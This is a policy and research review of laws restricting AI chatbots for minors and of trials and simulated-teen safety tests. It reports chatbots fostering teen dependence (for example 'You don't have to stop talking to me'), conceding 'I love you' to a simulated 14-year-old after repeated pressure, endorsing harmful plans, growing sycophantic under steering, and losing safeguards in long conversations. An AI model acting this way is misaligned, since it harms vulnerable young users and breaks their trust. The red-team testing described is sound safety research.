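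SB 1119 lets companies either establish a user's age or give every user the children's protections. Companies that establish age rely first on an age bracket supplied by the device's operating system or app store. Giving everyone the children's protections would avoid age checks but would also impose a two-hour cap on adults.

### China, Illinois and Congress

China took a narrower approach in 2026 and banned virtual partners and virtual relatives for minors. A rule that names roles is comparatively easy to apply to a catalogue of characters, because a reviewer can remove everything labelled "boyfriend" or "grandmother". It works less well for roles without such labels. The invented older friend is neither a partner nor a relative, and a general-purpose assistant can come to act as either without being listed in a catalogue.

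Illinois's 2025 law restricts a service rather than a relationship. It bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it, and limits how therapists can use AI with clients. The law protects adults as well as minors, so operators don't need to check ages. But people often discuss their troubles with chatbots that aren't marketed as therapists, and a law about therapy services is hard to apply to those conversations. New York's ban on implying a professional relationship would stop a chatbot from posing as a minor's therapist, however the company described its product.

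The GUARD Act, led by Senator Josh Hawley, is the main proposal in Congress for a ban on AI companions. It would ban them for minors and make companies criminally liable if their chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from his office. Chatbots would also have to tell users of every age that they are not human and have no professional credentials. Civil liberties and privacy groups considered the bill's language too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

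The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026 and reported it to the full Senate on 11 May, as U.S. Congress' *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026) records. It has not become law, so for now the states are setting the rules. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. A Senate committee has since advanced four competing proposals on children's online safety, including chatbots, and the House has passed its own package, which several senators called "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

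### The case for New York's breadth, and the objections

In its memo, Common Sense Media defends the broad definition on two grounds. The first is that more young people use general-purpose chatbots than companions, and these chatbots can produce the same types of harm. The second is that pupils can move from schoolwork to personal topics, after which they trust the answers more. Common Sense Media gives no figures for how often this shift happens, but if it is common, a law confined to products sold as companions would miss many of the conversations that matter.

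The argument is weaker as a defence of leaving out an exemption for education. If the danger lies in the change of subject, a tutor that cannot change the subject does not pose that danger. New York could have exempted education too, with the same "unable to respond" condition, and still largely achieved the supporters' aims.

Opponents first complained that the wording was vague. CCIA argued that businesses could not tell in advance what counts as flattery, as a matter "personal to the user" or as simulated companionship. It also pointed out that a ban on encouraging users to isolate themselves could cover basic public health advice, such as staying at home with flu. Legislators removed some of the provisions that critics disliked most, including private lawsuits and a ban on first-person pronouns that would have applied to a shopping bot saying "I found three options for you". But they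 broadened the wording on flattery. The version CCIA criticised covered chatbots that prioritised flattery over the user's safety, while the final act forbids flattery whether or not safety is at stake.

The complaint persisted after the amendments. Levy quotes Justine Gluck, an analyst at the data protection non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, who saw uncertainty about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The attorney general can clarify the terms through regulations, but the act does not require her to.

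The second objection is that minors would lose tutoring. The Business Council claimed that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from essential tools, and that pupils whose families cannot afford private tutors would lose the most. The hard cases suggest that the bill's text restricts much less than that. The risk comes from how companies respond. A small firm that faces $25,000 per violation may find it cheaper to turn away everyone under 18 than to retrain its AI tutor not to ask about feelings. The Business Council wanted companies acting in good faith to have time to correct mistakes before facing penalties, which would have reduced that risk, but the final act does not include such a period.

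CCIA proposed applying the law only to children under 13, in line with the federal law on children's online privacy. It reasoned that a sixteen-year-old doing research needs more freedom than a seven-year-old playing games. That is true of access to information, but New York's scope limits restrict simulated relationships and leave most subjects open. A threshold of 13 would also exclude the teenagers whose deaths prompted much of this legislation. Built In reports that two of them, Sewell Setzer III and Adam Raine, were 14 and 16.

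The third dispute is about checking everyone's age. The Business Council objected that operators would have to collect sensitive data about adults in order to find the minors. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, also opposes age checks for all users, along with statutory time limits and what Ambrose calls scapegoating sycophancy. He proposes that parents set a "child flag" once on a device, and that apps and websites serving age-restricted content be required to check for it. This needs far less data, but a child whose parents never set the flag would be treated as an adult. California's use of an age bracket from the operating system resembles his proposal. New York's requirement to delete the data and offer an alternative to government identification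 meets only part of the privacy objection.

Supporters' public replies have mostly been about the stakes. Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the Assembly, cited Adam Raine's death and said that legislators could no longer tell parents they were failing to take children's safety seriously, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. The Assembly passed the bill unanimously. The stakes are a reason to act soon, but they do not settle whether a tutor may ask about a pupil's feelings.

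### Free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, and it protects minors as well as adults. Courts have not settled whether it protects a chatbot's output.

The best-known ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. He had formed a romantic attachment to a Character.AI character. The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the character's words. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the case to proceed. She was not prepared at that stage to hold that the output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify.

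Conway's ruling is narrower than supporters of regulation sometimes suggest. It was preliminary, does not bind other courts, and left the question open for later in the case. She also accepted that Character.AI could invoke its users' right to receive speech, which may matter more than any right of the company's own. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed her reasoning. The case also concerned a company's liability for its product's design, whereas S9051B is a direct government restriction on what chatbots may output.

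If courts treat chatbot output as protected speech, their rulings will depend heavily on whether each rule targets what the chatbot expresses, because courts are most suspicious of laws that single out speech by its content. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court held that video games are protected speech and struck down a California law against selling violent ones to minors. That precedent seems to count against New York's rule on fictional characters, since the blacksmith is much less disturbing than the games in that case.

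A more recent Supreme Court decision, *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), helps the state. It upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on websites with a large share of sexual material harmful to minors. New York can cite it to defend its ban on sexually explicit output. The decision is less useful for the other features, because the Court relied on the state's power to keep minors from sexual material, and no comparable tradition allows states to keep them from compliments or opinions.

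New York will probably argue that it regulates how a product works, not the ideas it conveys. This argument is fairly persuasive for the memory rule, since the chatbot can discuss any subject as long as it doesn't draw on personal details the user disclosed in the past. It is least persuasive for the rule against personal opinions, which lets a chatbot call a poem "widely admired" but not say that it likes the poem. The act has a severability clause, so a court could strike down the rule on opinions and leave the limits on memory and simulated relationships in force.

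## Randomised experiments on the kind of conversation

New York's law and Character.AI's ban are both based on the assumption that some kinds of conversation are riskier than others. Researchers can test this with a randomised trial, which assigns each participant a kind of conversation by chance. People who seek out a companion chatbot may already be lonelier than people who use a maths tutor, so comparing the two groups would reveal little about the chatbots' effects. Random assignment spreads such differences roughly evenly across large groups, so if the groups' outcomes later differ, the kind of conversation is the likely cause.

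### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Fang and colleagues, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, came closest to testing openness itself. They asked 981 adults to chat with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three types of conversation (open-ended, personal or non-personal) and one of three versions of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice). This gave nine groups of about 109 people each, or about 327 people per type of conversation.

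The trial's non-personal condition, with its daily prompts on subjects such as the history of technology, was the closest to a homework tool. The prompts set a subject, but ChatGPT could still discuss anything else. The trial therefore tested a daily nudge towards impersonal subjects, which is much weaker than an enforced limit.

Participants answered questionnaires on four outcomes. The questionnaires measured loneliness with eight questions, each scored from 1 to 4, and socialising with family and friends on a scale from 0 to 5. They measured emotional dependence and problematic (compulsive or excessive) use of the chatbot on separate scales from 1 to 5.

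In the revised version of their paper, Fang and colleagues report no significant effect of any assigned condition on these outcomes, even though the conversations differed between conditions. People assigned impersonal subjects finished the month about as lonely, sociable and dependent as people who chose their own.

A trial of this size could still miss a small effect. With 327 people in each group, it would usually detect a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's scores are spread), or a smaller one if the analysis adjusts for starting scores. That makes a large average effect unlikely, at least for adults who chat for a few minutes a day.

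In the first version of the paper, released in March 2025, the researchers noted that participants were less lonely on average after the study. But the study had no group without a chatbot, so nobody can tell whether ChatGPT was responsible or whether they would have felt better anyway.

### Heavy users and impersonal topics

Supporters of scope limits worry most about heavy chatbot users, so the results for this group matter more than the average. In the March 2025 version, among participants who spent longer with the chatbot, those given non-personal prompts were more emotionally dependent than those who chose their own topics. Loneliness and problematic use also rose more steeply with time in the non-personal group, though these differences were not statistically significant. Socialising was the only outcome that favoured the non-personal group, falling less steeply with time.

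There are good reasons to doubt this result, which would otherwise weaken the case for confining teenagers to homework help. The largest coefficient for a difference of this kind was 0.05, for socialising. That is roughly equivalent to a correlation of 0.05, which accounts for about a quarter of one per cent of the variation between people. The researchers also compared two types of conversation with the open-ended type on four outcomes. If those eight tests were independent and nobody corrected for their number, there would be about a one in three chance of at least one false positive. The result does not appear in the revised abstract.

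The trial therefore gives no good evidence that impersonal chat was more dangerous for heavy users. It also doesn't support the belief, on which homework-only policies depend, that impersonal chat was safer for them.

The revised paper reports that participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whatever type of conversation they had. The researchers randomised the type of conversation but not the time people spent with the chatbot beyond the daily minimum, so this is a correlation. Time with a chatbot may have made people lonelier, or lonelier people may have chosen to spend more time with it.

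Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which removes part of the problem but can't account for events during the month. For example, a man whose girlfriend leaves him in the second week will probably feel lonelier and also chat more, so at the end he will look like someone the chatbot made lonelier.

Both explanations could be true. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* features research by Folk and Dunn, who followed people over time. Those who felt emotionally isolated went on to use social chatbots more, and greater use predicted more emotional isolation four months later. This order of events makes it more plausible that chatbots contributed to the isolation, but this was not a randomised trial either, and chatbot use did not predict a significant loss of social connection.

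The distinction matters for time caps such as California's. If heavy use is mostly a symptom of loneliness, a cap takes away company without relieving the loneliness. To find out whether it is, researchers would have to randomly assign how many minutes people spend talking with the AI.

Participants in this trial averaged 5.3 minutes a day. Even the most active one averaged less than 28 minutes, far below California's default cap of two hours a day and the hypothetical fifteen-year-old's three hours a night.

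### Separating the chatbot's manner from the topic

The fifteen-year-old's older friend differs from a homework tool in both what it talks about and how it talks. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied topic and manner separately in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. The researchers, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, recruited a sample of 2,028 UK adults that matched the census on age, gender and race. Participants talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. About 9 per cent of those who began the conversations dropped out, with no difference between groups.

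The researchers varied how "relationship-seeking" the chatbot was. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, simulates emotion, claims to have had personal experiences, discloses more about itself over time and acts as if it is invested in the user. New York's law and OpenAI's rules for teenagers restrict much the same behaviours.

Kirk and colleagues changed the chatbot's manner by altering the model's internal workings, rather than by the usual method of giving it written instructions. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers used thousands of paired replies, one relationship-seeking and one distant, to find a "steering vector", *v*, a list of numbers that makes the model's replies more relationship-seeking when added to the activations. During each conversation they added λ*v* to the activations, where λ sets the dose. At λ =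 0 the model behaves as usual. Each participant had one of five doses, from −1, the most distant, to +1, the most relationship-seeking.

Steering lets researchers vary a model's style in small, measured steps, like doses in a drug trial. It also makes the style harder for users to change. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a chat, strongly steered models barely changed, while models given written instructions changed a great deal.

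Half the participants discussed emotional and personal subjects, and the other half debated UK policy. The researchers also gave half the participants a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions. The trial randomised role, topic and memory, which are three of the five things a scope limit can restrict.

The table shows the average effects of manner and topic. Figures are points on a 0–100 scale unless otherwise noted.

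| Outcome | Relationship-seeking rather than distant manner | Emotional rather than political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| Helpfulness | No significant difference | −4.3 |
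| Emotional health at the end | No significant difference | −0.06 standard deviations |

The chatbot's manner mostly affected how people saw it. Participants with a relationship-seeking version were 6 points sadder when each week's conversations ended. They also found it 11 points more engaging at first, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session as they tired of it and others warmed to the distant version. They did not find it more helpful, which is encouraging for role limits because it suggests that a company can make a chatbot less like a friend without making it less useful.

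The chatbot does not need to be cold, though. At the end of the trial, participants could spend a few unpaid minutes saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44 per cent did. Among those who said goodbye to the most distant version, 15.8 per cent felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5 per cent for the other versions.

Attachment peaked at a warmth dose of 0.5 and was lower at 1. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and placed the typical 2025 model at about 0.3. Ordinary assistants were therefore already fairly near the level that produced the most attachment, while an extremely affectionate character may put many adults off. This supports New York's decision to cover ordinary assistants as well as companions.

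Steering the chatbot towards simulated friendship also made it more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear. On the researchers' tests, sycophancy rose from 37 per cent at a dose of −1.5 to 89 per cent at +1.5. The trial used a narrower range of doses, but participants with relationship-seeking versions probably still received more flattery. It is therefore unclear how much of the attachment came from the chatbot's apparent feelings and how much from its agreeing with people.

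Topic had its largest effect on reliance, and the gap between emotional and political conversations grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. Some of this effect may come from how reliance was measured, since one of the two items asked whether participants had used the chatbot's information or acted on its advice that week. Someone discussing a row with her sister has more opportunity to act on advice within a week than someone debating railway policy.

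The effect on emotional health is harder to dismiss but very small. After a month, people who discussed emotional subjects had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. Kirk and colleagues also compared both groups with 1,506 other adults who had used the chatbot only once. Emotional health was no different in the group that discussed emotional subjects, but it was better in the group that discussed politics. The researchers suggest that emotional chats did no direct harm but took up time that could have been better spent. This comparison is weaker than the others because people were not randomly assigned to the two studies.

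This may be consistent with the MIT and OpenAI trial, where topic made no significant difference, because the UK trial had about 1,000 people per topic, three times as many, and could detect smaller effects. Everyone in the UK trial chose from a menu of 25 subjects, so there was no open-ended group. Its results are about intimacy and don't show whether a set menu is safer than free conversation.

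Participants noticed when the chatbot remembered them, but memory had no effect on their emotional or social health and little on most other outcomes. It made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend, by 3 points. Even when the chatbot had no memory, participants felt that relationship-seeking versions knew them better than distant ones did. Memory limits like New York's may therefore achieve little without a role limit as well. However, four weeks of short chats leaves little time for memories to accumulate, and a chatbot with a year of memories might affect people more.

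### Attachment, dependence and harm

Kirk and colleagues also looked for a pattern from research on addiction, in which people want something more while liking it less. They tracked liking through daily ratings and wanting through weekly measures of sadness at the end of the conversations. In 23 per cent of participants, liking fell while wanting rose.

The pattern was more common with relationship-seeking chatbots. The researchers express this as a "number needed to harm", the number of people who must be exposed for one more to be affected:

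number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk in exposed group − risk in comparison group)

The number was 23 for relationship-seeking rather than distant chatbots, a difference of about 4 percentage points, and also 23 for emotional rather than political topics. It was 11, or about 9 percentage points, for people who had both a relationship-seeking chatbot and emotional topics, compared with people who had neither. This last comparison is the closest the trial comes to comparing a companion chatbot with a task-bounded one, and it is the best experimental support for scope limits so far.

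"Harm" is too strong a word for what the researchers measured. They sorted people by whether liking and wanting went up or down, not by how much, so even a slight change could count. Sadness also rose in every group, mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the chatbot. Mild sadness at the end of a month-long study is less serious than giving up an activity such as swimming practice.

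The importance of these results depends on what attachment leads to. Relationship-seeking chatbots increased attachment but left emotional health unchanged over four weeks, with a margin of error of ±0.05 standard deviations. People who see attachment as an early stage of dependence will want to limit it before it grows, while those who think it matters only if it makes life worse can point out that, on average, it did not. A longer trial could settle this by checking whether the people who became most attached were doing worse a year later.

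### Experiments on companionship and therapy

Limiting open-ended conversation also takes away some of its benefits, and trials can measure how much is lost. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment in which Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues assigned first-year university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. One group chatted with Sam, a chatbot designed to act like a caring friend. Another texted a fellow first-year student they did not know, and the third wrote a one-sentence diary entry. According to PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness*, the assignment was random, and the diary served to rule out the effect of keeping a daily routine.

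Students felt less negative after talking to the chatbot Sam than after writing in the diary, but two weeks later, only those who had texted another student were less lonely. Kirk and colleagues similarly found that relationship-seeking chatbots improved people's mood immediately after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the month, and they found no lasting improvement in wellbeing.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial of 183 people that compared daily chats with an AI companion to daily word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. Four weeks after the trial, the word games proved more habit-forming than the companion, which is a reason not to treat every sign of habit as evidence of emotional dependence.

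For people in general, then, a few weeks with a companion chatbot seem to bring modest pleasure and little lasting benefit or harm. Results were different for Therabot, a chatbot that Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College built to treat mental illness. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) calls their test the first clinical trial of a therapy chatbot based on generative AI.

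*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, from the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, describes a trial of 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Researchers recruited them through advertisements on Meta's platforms and randomly assigned them to use the chatbot, Therabot, or join a waiting list. After four weeks, participants with depression who used Therabot had improved by about six points on a 27-point questionnaire, compared with fewer than three points for those on the waiting list. Anxiety and eating-disorder symptoms also improved more with Therabot. Participants said Therabot was about as easy to trust and communicate with as a mental health professional.

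These effects are much larger than any in the trials of ordinary chat. But people on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment, so the comparison can't separate the effect of Therabot's therapeutic technique from the effects of attention, daily prompts and the hope of getting better. Comparing Therabot with a general-purpose assistant or a human therapist would be more informative.

Therabot also had safeguards that companion chatbots lack. When it detected signs of suicidal thinking, it offered a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line. Staff reviewed the conversations and contacted participants when they saw a safety problem or bad advice. The trial's result therefore applies to a supervised chatbot. According to Refractor's *AI in Health*, Heinz said that no generative AI agent was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic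 Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) quotes him and his colleagues as saying that existing companion chatbots are "not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms".

Therabot complicates the argument for scope limits because it serves a narrow purpose through open-ended conversation. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports that the researchers attributed its success to three things: its basis in established psychotherapy, unrestricted access at any hour, and natural, personalised, open-ended dialogue. Scope limits take away the last two. A version for sixteen-year-olds would struggle under New York's rules, because a chatbot can't provide much useful therapy without asking how patients are feeling or recalling earlier sessions.

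The trial did not vary openness or access, so the researchers' explanation is still a guess. A Therabot with fixed exercises and a half-hour limit might have worked just as well. But restricting open-ended conversation for everyone could remove part of the treatment for people who are ill and properly supervised.

### Rare harm and teenagers

Trials of this size are likely to miss events like the deaths that prompted much of the legislation. If a severe harm affects a proportion *p* of users, the chance that a trial of *n* people contains no cases is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a trial with no cases can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only risks above about 3/*n*.

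Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button to end a conversation and report harm, and people pressed it only for technical problems. With no reports of harm among the 1,996 participants who began the conversations, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the risk is about 3/*n*, or 1 in 665. Character.AI had roughly two million users under 18 when it announced its ban. If their risk of severe harm were 1 in 2,000, a figure invented for illustration, about 1,000 of them would be severely harmed, yet a trial of the same size would have a 37 per cent chance of seeing no cases. This calculation assumes that everyone who came to harm would press the button, which is doubtful if the harm builds up between conversations.

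Averages can also hide harm to a small share of users. If 2 per cent of a company's one million users got worse by a full standard deviation and everyone else stayed the same, 20,000 people would be much worse off. The average would move by only 0.02 standard deviations, which is well within the margin of error in the UK trial.

The volunteers differ from the people the limits are for. The UK trial paid adults £12 an hour to talk to a chatbot the researchers had chosen for them. Someone who seeks out a chatbot for companionship may become attached more quickly. The MIT and OpenAI trial and the Therabot trial also recruited adults. Teenagers might form stronger bonds than adults or get bored sooner, and trials on adults can't show which.

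It would be hard to find a comparison group of teenagers who have never used a chatbot. *AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers* (2026) compared a chatbot called Carebot with the model it was based on, in a trial of 90 people aged 17 to 24 who look after a relative or friend. Only one of the 90 was new to AI chatbots, and more than half used them every day. In a group like this, assigning some people to no chatbot would test the effect of taking one away.

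Randomly assigning time limits to teenagers is much easier to justify than assigning fifteen-year-olds to three hours a night with a simulated friend, which would be unethical. A company about to introduce a two-hour cap could start with a random half of its teenage users and wait two months before extending it to the rest. During those two months, researchers could compare the two halves' sleep, loneliness and time with friends. Neither half would be able to chat for longer than before, and the trial would test time caps on the age group they are meant to protect.

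## Tests of chatbots with simulated users and long conversations

Assigning a suicidal fourteen-year-old to an untested chatbot would be unethical, but a researcher or another language model can play the role of the teenager. Such tests show how chatbots behave in risky conversations, whether telling them the user's age helps, and whether good behaviour lasts through a long conversation. The tests measure the chatbot's replies but not their effect on a person.

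### Telling the chatbot that the user is a teenager

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated 32,555 conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots, using 106 scenarios written by clinicians who treat adolescents. Each scenario set out the teenager's age and circumstances, an opening message and facts to reveal later. The scenarios covered urgent dangers such as suicide and abuse, medical and therapeutic advice, and attachment to the chatbot.

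A language model played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges, adapting its messages to the chatbot's replies. At certain points the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy differently. If the chatbot suggested telling a parent, for example, the teenager agreed in one copy and declined in another. If the chatbot refused a request, the teenager accepted the refusal, rephrased the request or pressed harder. Other copies varied how openly the teenager described the problem.

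These variations turned the 106 scenarios into 983 versions. Testing 18 chatbots on every version under two sets of instructions would have produced 35,388 conversations. The actual total was lower, partly because some chatbots never offered the help or set the limit that a comparison required.

In half the conversations, the researchers told the chatbot that the user was 13 to 17 years old and instructed it to put safety first, avoid romantic role-play and emotional dependence, and encourage the teenager to seek support from trusted people. They based these extra instructions on OpenAI's published principles for under-18s. Another language model scored every conversation on 22 criteria. The instructions cut the overall failure rate from 43.3 to 24.9 per cent, but their effect varied by subject.

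| Subject | Failure rate without the instruction | Failure rate with it |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide, self-harm, abuse and other urgent dangers | 37.1% | 24.5% |
| Medical and therapeutic advice | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| Romance and emotional dependence | 51.8% | 14.3% |

The instruction worked best on behaviour that it expressly forbade. A model can follow a rule against saying "I love you" more easily than it can notice a risk that a teenager only hints at. Failures on emotional dependence fell from 54 to 15 per cent, although most of the improved replies met the criterion only in part. The share that met it fully rose from 4 to 18 per cent. When a teenager hinted at suicide without mentioning it, chatbots missed the risk 52 per cent of the time with or without the instruction.

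The headline failure rates are higher than they would be for a typical conversation, because Mock and colleagues counted a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any of the copies. When they compared teenagers who accepted help with those who declined it, the failure rates in the separate copies were 20 to 24 per cent without the instruction and about 13 per cent with it.

Without the instruction, pressing harder after a refusal raised the failure rate by about 12 percentage points for both mental health diagnoses and help with substance misuse. With the instruction, the rise was 10 points for diagnoses and 4 for substance misuse.

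In one conversation, a simulated 14-year-old says that they found the chatbot, GPT-5.6 Luna, for homework ten months ago and have talked to it every night since. They ask it to say that it loves them. It declines twice, explaining that it has no feelings, then says the words but clearly labels them as pretence. On the seventh request, it writes "I love you" with no explanation. Several messages later, it apologises for blurring the boundary. The chatbot did not have the teen instruction in this conversation, but the case shows how a role limit can fail through a series of concessions, each slightly larger than the last.

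### Testing the product that teenagers use

Mock and colleagues tested the models through developer interfaces. ChatGPT for Teens adds its own settings, classifiers and parental alerts, so it could be more or less safe than the model alone. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes tests of the whole product. The institute, part of Common Sense Media, sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the August launch and half after. It rated the product an "unacceptable risk" and urged OpenAI to keep under-18s off ChatGPT until it is safe.

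Several of ChatGPT's protections worked. It refused explicit sexual role-play and generally gave no instructions for self-harm or extreme dieting. It declined to tell a simulated 13-year-old the minimum number of calories she could eat, and urged her to tell her mother and see a paediatrician.

The limit on simulated friendship was much weaker. ChatGPT said its favourite colour was "probably deep blue". When a tester said their friends thought they talked to it too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." The institute had received the same reply before the launch. ChatGPT turned down "I want to kiss you" but answered "Are you cheating on me?" as if it were the tester's partner.

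The institute's standard was strict: it counted even "I understand" as language that implies feelings. This may partly explain why its results differ from those of SAFE-Teen, in which OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, given the teen instruction, failed only 4.5 per cent of the time on romance and emotional dependence. Such a stock phrase is weak evidence of harm, but reassuring a teenager whose friends are worried is closer to what OpenAI's rule against fostering dependence should prevent.

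Psychiatrists had judged in advance that 201 of the mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a professional. ChatGPT supplied one 77 per cent of the time before the teen version launched and 74 per cent afterwards. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33 to 23 per cent, while the share that encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87 to 94 per cent. The teen version may not have caused these changes, since OpenAI could have updated the underlying model between the two rounds of tests. According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI said its own larger-scale data showed under-18s seeing hotline information more often over the period.

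The institute also created more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked them to parent accounts and used them to discuss suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. No parent account received an alert. OpenAI objected that much of this testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which takes about three hours. The institute checked and found that some accounts had been linked for longer, but it did not say how many, which makes the result less clear.

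Study Mode was easy to leave. Teenagers could choose "Show me the answer", and during Study Hours they could return to ordinary chat by deleting a short prefix from a message. With Study Mode off, ChatGPT usually suggested using it but completed all 80 assignments. Fried reports that OpenAI intended Study Hours to be flexible. The two sides agree on what the feature does but disagree about whether parents should expect it to keep teenagers in Study Mode.

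The institute's parent organisation campaigns for laws restricting chatbots, and it also receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026).

### Companion chatbots and general-purpose assistants

If companion chatbots handle crises worse than general-purpose assistants do, that is a reason to restrict companions in particular. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2025) compared 15 companion chatbots with 10 general-purpose assistants. In 75 conversations, a researcher posed as one of three adolescents: one with suicidal thoughts, one who had been sexually assaulted and one with a substance use problem. Two paediatricians scored the transcripts without knowing which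 chatbot each came from.

| Share of conversations in which the chatbot | Companion chatbots | General-purpose assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Responded appropriately | 22% | 83% |
| Showed empathy | 42% | 93% |
| Recognised that the user needed further care | 40% | 90% |
| Referred the user to a specific source of help | 11% | 73% |

Companion chatbots did worse even on empathy, their supposed strength. The study had three conversations per chatbot, which isn't enough to rank individual products, but the gap between the groups is too large to attribute to chance.

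The cause of the gap is less certain. A companion chatbot may run on a weaker model, be instructed to stay in character, or have fewer filters. Brewster and colleagues compared finished products, so they could not separate the effects of these differences. They also found that every general-purpose assistant had a policy on self-harm content, compared with only 7 of the 15 companions. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how much effort each company put into safety.

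SAFE-Teen suggests that failure rates depend on both the model and its instructions. With identical teen instructions, failure rates ranged from 7.5 per cent for one version of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 to 43.6 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. For Grok 4.5, the instructions cut failures on romance and emotional dependence from 64.5 to 5.6 per cent.

The type of character a chatbot plays may also matter. *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* describes a small test in which simulated teenagers proposed harmful plans. Two companion chatbots endorsed 58 per cent of the plans, while eight chatbots in the role of therapist endorsed 25 per cent. Both kinds offer open-ended emotional conversation, so openness alone doesn't explain the difference.

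A fairer comparison would run the same model as a plain assistant and as a companion character, with the same filters. If the gap vanished, lawmakers could require better models and safeguards instead of banning companions. If it remained, the case for role limits would be stronger.

### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

Most of these tests lasted minutes, but some people talk to chatbots for hours. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules.

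One proposed explanation is that the operator's instructions may lose influence as they become a smaller share of the conversation. Before each reply, the model processes the whole conversation so far, including the instructions at the beginning. A 250-word instruction makes up half of a 500-word conversation but only 1 per cent of a 25,000-word one. *Prompting Against Persona Drift (2026)* cites research that found models departing from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation and suggested this dilution as a cause. The explanation fits written instructions better than safety training, which changes the model itself and so isn't diluted as the conversation grows.

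*The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction (2026)* describes 100-turn conversations with three models instructed to be cold. All three became warmer and more human-like, moving back towards their usual style. This could be a serious weakness in role limits, which companies often write as instructions. A chatbot told to keep its distance from the invented fifteen-year-old might do so at first, then sound like her older friend again three hours later.

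Conversations can also become unsafe quickly. *TAF-MED (2026)* tested chatbots with simulated users who said they intended to treat themselves. Unsafe medical guidance appeared in 26 per cent of first replies, 63 per cent of second replies and 53 per cent of third replies. Of the conversations that began safely, 61 per cent later became unsafe. No time cap would prevent a failure in the second reply, and a company can't establish a chatbot's safety by testing only its first reply.

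Telling a chatbot that it is talking to a child does not seem to stop its replies from getting worse over a conversation. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI (2026)* found that stating a child's age improved the quality of replies, but quality still fell at about the same rate as when the age was not stated.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to notice warning signs that build up gradually. OpenAI reports that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50 per cent in its own difficult test cases. It did not give the starting rate, so the rise could have been from 40 to 60 per cent or from 60 to 90 per cent.

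### Persona drift and the subject of conversation

The subject of a conversation may matter as much as its length. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a way to measure persona drift using a model's activations. Kirk and colleagues also worked with activations in the UK trial of chatbot manner.

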